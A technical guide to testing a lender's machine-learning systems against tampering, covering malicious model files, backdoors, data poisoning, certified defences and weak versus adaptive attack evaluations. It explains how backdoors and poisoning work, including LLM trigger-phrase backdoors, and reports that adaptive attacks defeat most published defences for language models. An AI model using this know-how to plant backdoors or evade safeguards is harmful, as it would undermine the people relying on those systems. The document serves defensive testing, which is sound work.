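For D, the tester should therefore use the number of documents that D actually retrieves. The tester lists who can edit each document, changes one document in the copy and reruns a set of old requests. The lender also needs to log which version of each document D read for each decision. Otherwise, someone could edit the policy for an afternoon and then restore it, and nobody could explain the pauses made during that time.

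### The model file and the registry

Many model files can hold commands as well as numbers. Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, a collection of research from the security company NCC Group, describes working attacks on files for scikit-learn, PyTorch and Keras, three widely used machine-learning libraries. Loading the file was enough to run the attacker's commands, even if nobody asked the model for a prediction. Anyone who can replace C's file may therefore gain control of the computer that runs C. The tester can demonstrate this safely on the copy with a file that only writes one line to a log when it is loaded. The result may depend on the library's version, so the copy should use the same version as the live system.

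An attacker may be able to substitute a different model without permission to replace the stored model file. Anley explains that some programs build the file's location partly from a value in the user's request, so an attacker who can upload a file elsewhere can direct the program to it. Some training servers accept jobs from anyone who can reach them over the network. TensorFlow's default server is one of them, according to its documentation. These servers frequently share a network with the live system, although companies often assume the two are far apart.

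Anley advises treating a downloaded model like downloaded software, by checking where it came from, requiring a cryptographic signature and scanning it for malware. A scan can find hidden commands but not parameters that someone has changed to let certain loans through. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given file, and anyone can check it. The tester changes one parameter in the copy's model file and tries to load the file. If it loads, the system isn't checking the signature at loading, even if it checked when someone uploaded the file.

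Last year's version of C still has a valid signature, so someone who can't create a model may be able to bring back an old one that misses this year's frauds. The tester should try to upload, sign, activate and delete a version from each role's account. If a data scientist can do all four, they could run a weakened C from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. and then restore the proper version. The registry's log would show this, unless the same account can edit the log.

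An attacker who controls the computer can change the model in memory without touching the stored file, so the file's signature remains valid. Winder and colleagues describe a laboratory demonstration that changed a malware detector's parameters while it was running and could make it miss one specific piece of malware. Such changes are hard to spot because programs alter their memory all the time. Sending the live model the same 500 cases every day and comparing the scores would reveal a broad change, but probably not one that affects a single file.

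### Thresholds, allow lists and outages

Changing a setting takes no knowledge of machine learning. On the copy, the tester logs in under each role and tries to raise the threshold from 60 to 79, the score at which C sends an application to an investigator. The tester notes whether the system requires a second person's approval and how long it takes anyone to notice the change. Even without a settings log, the daily totals may reveal it. If 50 applications usually go to review each day and one day only three do, either the applicants or the threshold changed.

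Suppose the lender also has an allow list of repeat borrowers whose applications skip C. The tester adds an invented borrower and checks whether the entry records a name, a reason and an expiry date. A search for loans paid out without a score should find everyone who used the list, and the lender can ask for an explanation of each loan.

The tester then switches C off, at which point investigators are supposed to take every application. If 400 arrive each day and six investigators can each judge 30, then 220 are left over every evening. The written fallback doesn't cover those, so the tester needs to watch what staff do with them. A manager might tell staff to pass anything under €5,000, and an attacker who learned of this would ask for €4,900. The attacker might also be able to cause the outage. Winder and colleagues describe "sponge" attacks, which use inputs that take a model far more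 time or energy to process than other inputs of the same size.

Each of these changes should leave evidence, and the tester should check that it does.

| What the tester changes on the copy | Evidence that should remain | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| A training label | The old and new labels, with a name and time | The system overwrites the old label |
| The model file | A fingerprint that doesn't match the signed file | The attacker can sign files |
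| The live version | An entry in the registry's log | The same account can edit the log |
| Parameters in memory | Different scores on a fixed set of cases | The change affects only one chosen case |
| A threshold | An entry in the settings log, and unusual daily totals | The change lasts only a few minutes |
| The allow list | An entry with a name and reason, and a loan without a score | Several people share one account |
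| The model's availability | An error log, and decisions marked "fallback" | The system records them as ordinary passes |

Poor records of an outage can also contaminate the training data. If the system records every fallback decision as an ordinary pass, C may later learn from cases that neither C nor an investigator examined.

### Backdoors that testing can't find

A signed file and a complete log don't show that the people who trained the model were honest. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a company to train its loan model. The company delivers an accurate model with a backdoor. It then sells applicants a service that tells them which very small changes to their details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, will make the model approve them.

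The researchers prove that the company could make such a backdoor undetectable, meaning that no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

Their first theorem concerns a tester who can only submit inputs and see answers. It assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The trainer can add a signature check to any kind of model. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives its ordinary answer. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can feasibly find even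 one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A million tests without a suspicious answer are therefore no evidence that this backdoor is absent.

The proof applies only if the input has room for a signature. If an applicant could alter only the last two digits of the loan amount, a tester could try all 100 possibilities. An email attachment can have thousands of spare bytes, so this backdoor is a more realistic concern for the attachment scanner, model A, than for a short form. A tester who can read the model's parameters may also find the signature check, because the basic construction does not hide it.

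The second theorem covers a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network that combines the inputs at random, takes the cosine of each combination and adds up the results with learned weights:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ at random. The dishonest trainer runs the same program on the same data but draws them from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts each gᵢ · x by a whole number plus about one half. This shifts the angle in each cosine by about half a turn, ignoring full turns. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign, and so does the answer. Distinguishing the rigged numbers from ones drawn by an honest trainer would be as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many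 dimensions.

AI systems found new attacks on lattice problems in 2026, but these don't appear to affect the theorem. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, Anthropic's new quantum attack works on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Anthropic reported no improvement against lattices without that structure, and the theorem relies on arbitrary lattices, which need not have it.

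This theorem makes provenance, the record of where a model came from and how it was made, more important than any inspection of the finished model. Even proof that the company ran the right program on the right data isn't enough, because the trainer can compromise the model by tampering only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly. For C, someone outside the data science team can choose the seed, a short number from which the training program derives all its random numbers. If an independent run with the same code, data and seed produces a file with the same fingerprint, the trainer added nothing to the file. This check doesn't detect poisoned data, which would produce the same poisoned model in both runs.

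### Later results and possible remedies

The second theorem shows that the backdoor is hidden but doesn't show that it is useful to an attacker. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently do better against that type of network than the key's owner can. They construct a stronger backdoor for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random compression of the inputs and whose later layers meet certain limits. For any input, the key's owner can find a different input that gets almost the same output, which is infeasible without the key under standard cryptographic assumptions. The attacker can't make the network give whatever answer they like, so this backdoor would be useful only if the altered input also served their purpose.

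Two other groups studied models closer to those in everyday use. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, altered image classifiers that had already been trained. Their trigger worked more than 93% of the time on a standard collection of small photographs, and three detection tools did little better than guessing across all their experiments. They also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that the backdoor is undetectable. But Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, point out that the proof compares the backdoored model with a clean model with random noise added, not with the original. A buyer who knew the original file's fingerprint would notice the change at once. Eggen and colleagues built a similar backdoor that survived every removal method they tried unless the method ruined the model,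 but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

An attacker who can influence only the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. The attacker therefore cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

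The defender needs examples of inputs with and without the trigger, but may have none with the trigger before an attack. The lender should therefore keep every suspicious application in full after an incident. NIST also mentions "poison forensics", which traces an attack back to the training examples responsible. This works only if the lender still has those examples.

It may also be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, give the example of a tax office whose fraud model has a secret trigger in the way a taxpayer writes their address. One known defence adds random noise to the input several times and averages the answers. A malicious trainer can defeat it by corrupting the answers for all the inputs nearby as well. The paper instead asks the model about random inputs that are not close to the suspicious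 one and works out the answer from those. If the correct score f were exactly proportional to its inputs, for example, then for any random u

f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u)

and neither question would contain the trigger in x. The actual method also makes the random inputs look like ordinary cases and allows for some wrong answers. It works only where the truth follows a suitable pattern, such as a nearly linear one, and there is little reason to expect that of fraud.

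### The path for the attachment scanner

Model A's vendor retrains it on files and reports from all its customers, so people who have never dealt with the lender can influence which attachments reach its staff:

file from any sender → a customer's scanner → that customer's report → vendor's label → training data → new model → update server → lender's mail server → delivery or quarantine

| Point on the path | Who can write there | What the lender can do |
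|---|---|---|
| Files | Anyone who can email a customer | Ask which files the vendor collects |
| Reports of missed or wrongly blocked files | Every customer, including an attacker who buys a subscription | Test whether one report changes a decision |
| Labels | The vendor's analysts, and any outside products the vendor relies on | Ask how many sources must agree |
| Training and release | The vendor's staff and suppliers | Ask whether one person can release a version alone |
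| Updates | Whoever controls the update server | Test whether the scanner refuses an altered update |
| Exceptions and the 60-second limit | The lender's IT staff | Check the settings log |

Attackers have targeted services that learn continuously from new submissions. NIST describes several large efforts to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails so that other malicious emails would get through. In another case, someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which caused VirusTotal to misclassify that family.

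A's own mistakes can also enter its training data. If A delivers a new kind of malware and no customer reports it, the vendor may eventually take the lack of reports as a sign that the file is harmless. The lender should ask how long the vendor waits before doing so and whether anyone examines a sample of the unreported files.

With the vendor's permission, the tester can measure how much one report of a mistake changes A's decisions. The tester chooses a harmless program, written in-house, that A wrongly blocks, and reports the mistake from a single account. Suppose A delivers the program two hours later and nobody at the vendor has asked about the report. The tester then changes one byte that doesn't affect how the program works and sends it again. If A blocks the new copy, the vendor probably made an exception for that exact file. If A delivers the new copy and other programs built the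 same way, the report had a wider effect, and an attacker could try the same thing with a harmless file that resembles their malware.

The lender can't inspect the vendor's training data, but it can run the same 500 known malicious files through A in an isolated environment after every update. If A used to block all of them and now misses three from the same family, the lender can ask the vendor about those misses.

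The path also affects the order of testing. The lender put A last because its laptops scan each file again when someone opens it. If the laptops run the same vendor's model and receive the same updates, a poisoned update would weaken both scans, and A should be tested first.

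## Measuring exposure to poisoning by retraining on altered data

After showing that a loan officer can change what model C learns, the tester still has to find out how many changes it would take to get frauds past the model. To do this, the tester poisons a copy of the training data, trains new models on it, and compares them with models trained on unaltered data.

1. Copy the whole training process, including the programs that collect, clean and label the records and the step that sets the threshold.
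2. Choose an attacker, a channel that this attacker could use, and the decision the attacker wants to change.
3. Add a dose at the start of that channel. The dose is the number or share of training examples that the attacker controls.
4. Retrain several times at each dose, with a different random seed each time.
5. Retrain as many times without a dose.
6. Run all the models on the same test cases.

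The tester should insert the poisoned records where an attacker would, because cleaning programs further along may remove some of them. If 250 records go in and only 180 reach the training table, the tester should report both numbers. The tester should also add 250 ordinary records to the unpoisoned data so that both sets are the same size.

Two models trained on the same data usually differ slightly, because training involves random choices such as the order of the records. Severi and colleagues, in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), ran one attack on a detector of malicious PDF files 50 times and found that small amounts of poisoned data worked much better in some runs than in others. A tester who retrained only once could have seen either a strong effect or a weak one.

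### What each kind of poisoning does to the figures

General damage, a chosen wrong decision and a backdoor each need their own measure.

| Attacker's goal | What to measure | Does overall accuracy show it? |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | False blocks and false passes on ordinary cases | Usually |
| One chosen wrong decision | How often the retrained models get the chosen case wrong, repeated for many chosen cases | Hardly ever |
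| Backdoor | How many malicious cases pass when they carry the trigger | No, if the test cases don't contain the trigger |

Suppose C decides 97% of 10,000 test applications correctly, and retraining on the same data changes that figure by 0.1 percentage points, or ten applications. An attacker who gets one chosen application wrongly approved lowers accuracy by 0.01 points, which is too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between retraining runs.

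In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues measured both general damage and wrong decisions chosen by the attacker in the 2008 attack mentioned earlier. Their target, SpamBayes, scores each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. To cause general damage, they put 90,000 common words in each attack message. With 101 of these messages in a training set of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which any user would have noticed.

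The researchers tried to block one chosen message at a time, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, by filling their spam with words they expected that message to contain. With 300 attack messages added to 5,000 ordinary ones, guessing 30% of a target's words changed the filter's decision on 60% of the 20 targets.

They also tried a defence that trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if it harms the filter's performance too much. The defence caught every message from the general attack and rejected no ordinary spam. It could not detect messages aimed at a single target email, because it measured harm only on mail the user already had, and the target email had not yet arrived. A tester who measures poisoning only on a general test set will also miss targeted attacks.

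Severi and colleagues' main experiment shows that a backdoor can have little effect on accuracy. They attacked a tree-based detector of Windows malware that read 2,351 values from each file. Their trigger was a fixed combination of eight of those values, which they added to harmless files without changing the labels. With 6,000 such files in a training set of 600,000, the detector caught on average fewer than 3% of the malicious files that carried the trigger. It had caught all of these files before the attack. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average.

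This attacker could set any value and knew the model. In a version that was harder for the attacker, the researchers limited the trigger to 17 values that a program could change in a real file, and prepared it on a different model. This attack was much weaker, and the detector caught about 55% of the malware with the trigger, but missing the other 45% or so is still a serious failure for a malware detector.

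A backdoor test needs two comparisons. The trigger may help a malicious case even without poisoning, as an evasion, so the tester also adds it to the cases that the undosed models judge:

effect of the poison = pass rate with trigger, dosed − pass rate with trigger, undosed

The tester then runs the poisoned models on the same cases without the trigger. If these cases also pass more often, the poisoning has weakened the models more generally.

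### Choosing which records to add

An attacker who wants the most harmful records has to solve one problem inside another. The attacker chooses the records, but the training program then chooses the model:

choose the poison P that maximises gain(θ), where θ is what training produces from D + P

Here D is the clean data, θ stands for the model's parameters, and gain measures how well the resulting model serves the attacker. This is a bilevel (two-level) optimisation problem. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) explain that solving it directly means retraining the model for every candidate record. If one retraining takes ten minutes, comparing 1,000 candidates for a single record would take about a week, and choosing 250 records one after another would take almost five years.

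Attackers and testers therefore use shortcuts, which can leave traces. The attack that Gulciftci and Gursoy studied skips the retraining and places its records close together, near the centre of one class. In tests on images, two of their four defences found every poisoned record by looking for such clusters. If the lender's cleaning program removed records placed this way, the tester would know that the program stops this shortcut, but not that C resists poisoning.

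Simple label changes are often enough to poison a model. According to NIST, they are effective at causing a chosen wrong decision when the attacker controls the labels, because the attacker only has to add several mislabelled examples. The tester can therefore imitate a dishonest fraud investigator by marking frauds as honest, without any optimisation. If this attack works, the lender has a problem, and a more sophisticated attack would add little to the finding.

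Changing labels is a poor test of general damage to the model, which may require a large share of wrong labels. It is also a poor test of attackers who can submit cases but not label them, because they need records that get the right label and still mislead the model. If the label changes fail, the tester should try records crafted this way before drawing any conclusion.

For simple models such as linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold, the tester can estimate the smallest number of label changes needed to alter a particular decision. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, give the example of a loan applicant who poisons the data to get their own loan approved. In their experiments on handwritten digits, changing two labels out of thousands was enough for such a classifier to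 misclassify a particular 0 as a 4.

Gupta and colleagues prove that finding the exact minimum is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Their tool calculates lower and upper limits for it. The tool assumes that the attacker doesn't know how the victim trains the model, and checks whether any linear classifier could fit the changed labels and make the chosen mistake. The lender's training might produce a different classifier, so the tester should still retrain with those labels changed. The tool could also help a refused applicant by identifying a small set of labels that may have decided the case, so that someone could check whether they are correct.

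### Rules learned from a few hundred requests

A very small amount of altered data may be enough to poison a system that learns from little data. A web application firewall inspects the requests that people's browsers send to a website. Most of these firewalls look for known attacks, but some learn what each field on a form normally contains and block everything else. *WAPP* (2026) tests what happens when attackers send requests during the learning period.

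The researchers learned a rule for a username field from 990 legitimate requests. They then poisoned the data with attack requests, as if an existing firewall had let them through, and tried ten attacks on the resulting rule. Without poison, the rule blocked all ten. With 0.2% poison, or about two requests, it let through an average of 1.7 attacks over three runs. With 0.5%, or about five requests, it let through five, and with 1% it let through all ten. It never blocked any of the 15 legitimate test usernames, so customer complaints would not have revealed the poisoning.

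Three of the ten attacks got through in a free-comment field before any poisoning, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks. A tester who had not also tested an unpoisoned model would have attributed those three to the poisoning.

The researchers also built a filter that keeps suspicious requests out of the training data. With the filter on, the username rule blocked all ten attacks even at 10% poison, but it also blocked 12 of the 15 legitimate usernames. Testers who repeat a poisoning test after adding a defence should count false blocks again.

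### Whether the count or the share matters

A dose of 250 records in 50,000 can be stated as a count or as a share (0.5%). Adding training data protects the model only if the attack's success depends on the share, because an attacker would then need twice as many poisoned records when the data doubles. If success depends on the count, the same number of records is enough however much the data grows.

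In the largest experiment on this question, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the finished model produced gibberish after the phrase.

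The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. They taught a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

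A simple calculation suggests why the count mattered in these experiments and why it won't always. Suppose a model learns the fraud rate among records that share some feature. If f of the m ordinary records with that feature are frauds, and an attacker adds k records with the label "honest", the model sees a fraud rate of

f / (m + k)

| Feature | Frauds among ordinary records | Fraud rate before | After 250 poisoned records |
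|---|---|---|---|
| A common model of phone | 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% | 19% |
| A rare combination of answers | 80 of 100 | 80% | 23% |
| An invented employer | No ordinary record names it | Unknown | 0% |

If the lender's data doubled, the number of ordinary records with the common phone would double too, and the attacker would need twice as many poisoned records for the same effect. The invented employer would still appear only in the attacker's records, just as Souly and colleagues' trigger probably appeared only in theirs. The number of poisoned records is therefore the better measure for a backdoor with a unique trigger, while their share of the data is better for general damage. For attacks on a whole group of cases, NIST reports that the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the group's size.

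The poisoned share of the training data also depends on what the tester counts. When Nelson and colleagues' attack messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the ordinary messages together. Because SpamBayes learns from words, the 2% figure greatly understates how much of the training data was poisoned.

The finding that clean data doesn't weaken a unique trigger may well apply to classifiers, but the number 250 doesn't. Severi and colleagues needed about 1,500 files to get more than half of the triggered malware past their detector, while the username rule failed with about five requests. Both experiments kept the amount of clean data fixed, so neither can show whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the data mattered. Many tree-building programs also don't create rules that cover fewer than a set number of records, often about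 20, so a few poisoned records may have no effect on a tree model.

The model in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment is the closest to a decision-making model, because it learned to choose between refusing and complying. Their results from training models from scratch are less useful to the owner of a finished product, because the team did not test whether those backdoors survive the later training that turns a language model into a usable product. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

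*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that more data can still help a defender. The conjecture is that if the lender has N records, and the most efficient training method needs n clean records to get a decision right, the best possible defence tolerates a number of poisoned records proportional to N/n. With ten times as much data, that defence would tolerate ten times as many poisoned records. This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' results, because their models were trained in the ordinary way, without such a defence.

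### Four doses for the lender's fraud score

Suppose C's monthly training job takes in 50,000 new records. The lender's system saves a record whenever someone edits an application, so one application can produce several records. An attacker pays a loan officer €12 to write an invented employer into an honest customer's application and then restore the real one. When the customer makes the first payment, the system labels every saved version honest, including the one with the invented employer. The attacker later names that employer in fraudulent applications.

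The tester does the same on the copy with 0, 50, 250 and 500 records and retrains C five times at each dose. For the test cases, the tester takes 200 confirmed frauds that are not in the training data and writes the invented employer into each one. A fraud passes if it scores below 60. The results might look like this:

| Poisoned records | Share of the month's records | Frauds that passed, of 200, in five retrainings | Average pass rate | Overall accuracy |
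|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 23, 24, 26, 27, 29 | 12.9% | 97.1–97.3% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 24, 25, 27, 30, 31 | 13.7% | 97.1–97.3% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 66, 74, 85, 91, 94 | 41.0% | 97.1–97.3% |
| 500 | 1% | 129, 138, 141, 146, 151 | 70.5% | 97.0–97.3% |

Without poison, between 23 and 29 frauds passed. At a dose of 50, three of the five results are within that range and the other two are barely above it. At 250, even the lowest result is more than twice the highest result without poison, but overall accuracy did not reveal the increase. A dose of 250 is therefore the smallest tested that clearly works, and it costs the attacker 250 × €12 = €3,000.

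Five retrainings are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. If a dose had no effect, every ordering of the ten results (five dosed and five undosed) would be equally likely. There are 252 ways to choose which five are highest, so the chance that the dosed models have the five highest results is 1/252, or 0.4%. The tester tried three doses, which raises the chance of at least one such false alarm to at most 1.2%.

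Fifty records could still be harmful despite this result, because five retrainings could easily miss an increase of one or two percentage points, and better-chosen records might have a larger effect at the same dose. The tester can narrow the gap between tested doses by trying 100 and 150 records.

Running the same 200 frauds again with their original employers shows whether the effect depends on the employer's name. If about 20 pass at every dose, the poison works as a backdoor. If the number rises with the dose, C has become worse at catching fraud in general.

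The attack would pay for itself quickly. With the selfie-check odds, loan size and identity cost used earlier, the expected profit per identity is

without poison: 0.129 × 0.5 × €8,000 − €200 = €316

with 250 records: 0.41 × 0.5 × €8,000 − €200 = €1,440

At an extra €1,124 per identity, the attacker would recover the €3,000 after three identities. A loan officer who altered 25 applications a day would need ten working days, though the attacker would also have to wait for the next training job and the first payments. The price of €12 a record is the least reliable figure in this calculation, because few people would risk prosecution for €3,000. Even at €100 a record, the attacker would recover the cost after 23 identities.

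To find out whether the number of poisoned records or their share of the training data matters for C, the tester can put the same 250 records into two months of data (100,000 records). If the pass rate stays near 41%, the number matters. If it falls to about the level that 125 poisoned records produce in one month's data, the share matters. The tester should also train the following month's version without adding poisoned records, because an effect that disappears after a month gives the attacker much less time to exploit it.

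The records the testers did not poison may already contain someone else's poison. The test measures the effect of adding more poisoned records, so it can't show that the current C is clean.

### Guarantees that cover every attack

If retraining shows that a particular attack works with 250 altered records, a better attack might still need only 30. A certified bound, by contrast, gives a number of altered records at which no attack of a stated kind can change a particular decision.

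The best-known method, Deep Partition Aggregation (Levine and Feizi, 2020), divides the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part based only on that record's contents, so adding or removing a record doesn't move any others. The change therefore affects only one part and the model trained on it, which changes at most one vote.

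Suppose 50 models judge a loan application, 34 vote to refuse it and 16 vote to pass it. An attacker who adds nine records can change at most nine votes, which gives 25 to 25. If a tie counts as a refusal, the refusal stands. The number of added or removed records that can't change the decision is

(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

If a tie would go to the runner-up, the lender must subtract one from the gap before dividing. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the attacker removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong to another part. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered records.

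The guarantee covers any records the attacker could invent, including those that plant a backdoor. It applies to each decision separately, so a decision made by a close vote may have no protection. Levine and Feizi report the median, which is the largest number of changes under which at least half of the test images are guaranteed to be classified correctly.

| Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated, median |
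|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

For the photographs, the guarantee covers nine images in 50,000, or 0.018%, and 70% accuracy would be too low for most uses. The guarantee can never cover more examples than half the number of parts. More parts raise that limit, but each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, which is why 250 parts did worse than 50 on the photographs.

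The bounds are much better when the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn from all the unlabelled images and only the labels have to stay in separate parts. With 1,000 parts, this version tolerated 392 label changes on the same photographs, and its accuracy was 89%.

The voting also slows classification. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, used 1.28 million images and made each model smaller as the number of parts grew. Training with 16 parts took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single large model. But classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, or 78 seconds when the computer handled more images at once. That delay would probably be acceptable for a lender but might be too long for a malware scanner that checks every file.

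Accuracy would be a bigger obstacle for C. With 50 parts, each model would train on 1,000 records, with only about ten frauds among them if the fraud rate is 1%. The guarantee could not exceed 25 records, a tenth of the dose that worked in the retraining test. The lender would also have to keep all versions of an application in the same part, or one applicant could influence several votes.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) raises the guarantees by reusing each record in several overlapping sets. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, the voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible if they use the most efficient training method. Small bounds may therefore reflect how much data the task needs as well as the weakness of the method.

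Other researchers try to certify ordinary training without dividing the data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) calculates limits on what training could produce under any permitted poisoning, even if the attacker knows every detail of the process. Those limits are valid but can be too wide to be useful. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, make the limits exact by writing the poisoning, the training and the final test as a single optimisation problem. The solution gives both the worst possible attack and an exact guarantee. So far they have done this only for small linear models, and each result holds for one random seed and one order of the data.

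### Models that only the vendor can retrain

The lender can't retrain the attachment scanner, the selfie check or the payment-relief model itself, but it can ask the vendors to retrain them and run the lender's test cases on versions trained with and without the altered data. A vendor can return the pass rates without revealing its data or model.

| Question for the vendor | What a useful answer contains |
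|---|---|
| How many training examples can one customer or account contribute? | A number per training run, and how the vendor enforces it |
| Have you retrained the model on poisoned data? | The channel, the doses and the number of retrainings |
| What did you measure? | Results for a chosen wrong decision and a backdoor, as well as accuracy |
| How long do you hold new data before the model learns from it? | A minimum time, and who can shorten it |
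| Can you remove one account's data and retrain? | The date of the last rehearsal and how long it took |

The holding time matters because an attacker can act quickly. According to NIST, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016, and users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. A vendor that waits a few weeks before retraining has time to notice 5,000 similar reports from new accounts.

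Some vendors let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. A customer can run the dose test on that stage without seeing the model's parameters, as Souly and colleagues did with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The test measures exposure to poisoning through the customer's own examples, but not through the vendor's earlier training.

A tester could also poison a surrogate model trained on public data. Severi and colleagues designed a trigger using one type of malware detector, then used it to poison another type. Poisoning 1% of the second detector's training data made it catch about 82% less of the malware that carried the trigger. A surrogate can therefore show that an attack is plausible, but not how many poisoned records an attack on the vendor's model would need, because that depends on data and cleaning programs the tester hasn't seen.

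Even with full answers, the lender can't tell whether the current model is already poisoned. NIST describes tools that inspect finished models for backdoors, but most are for image classifiers and look for a fixed trigger pattern. A more general tool requires training thousands of models for comparison, and a backdoor planted by whoever trained the model may be undetectable. If a vendor won't run the test, the lender should record the effective dose as unknown. A vendor's statement that it has never seen a poisoning attack doesn't establish the dose, because a successful backdoor would leave the model's accuracy figures unchanged.

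## Telling a robust model from a weak test

A vendor that runs an attack test may report that no attack succeeded. The model may be robust, or the attacks may have been too weak to expose a vulnerability. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare such a report to a mathematical proof of impossibility. Just as a reader can reject a flawed proof without proving the opposite, a buyer can reject the conclusion of a flawed test without breaking the model.

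### Defences that only stopped the test

Gradient attacks need a gradient that points towards inputs that evade the model. A defence can make the gradient useless, often by accident, without removing any of those inputs. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. Some contained a step with no useful gradient, some changed the input at random so that the gradient kept changing, and some used such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became extremely large. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

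An image-cleaning filter's output looks much like its input, so an attacker can get around the filter by running the image through it as usual but calculating the gradient as if the filter weren't there. The gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to an evasive image.

Researchers then began to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat one particular defence, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used known tools to get past all 13 newer defences they examined, although almost all had already faced adaptive attacks. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. In others, the attack maximised a quantity that had little to do with success, so it would have failed even if it had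 found the maximum. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty published defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

### Attack quality in 2025 and 2026

The same thing has happened with language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences. Attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Against two defences that only mark or repeat parts of the model's instructions, a fixed collection of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers gave the attacker a great deal of computing power, so these rates indicate what a determined group could achieve rather than what an ordinary borrower would achieve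 against the lender's model D.

*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a similar failure in defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing a model's training data. Researchers had kept testing these defences with fixed attacks, and simple adaptations of those attacks recovered substantially more data against most of the defences.

A test's result depends on the software used as well as the choice of attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result any of them achieved. One refined version of projected gradient descent scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another, on the same photographs. The lender should therefore ask for the library, its version and the settings as well as the attack's name.

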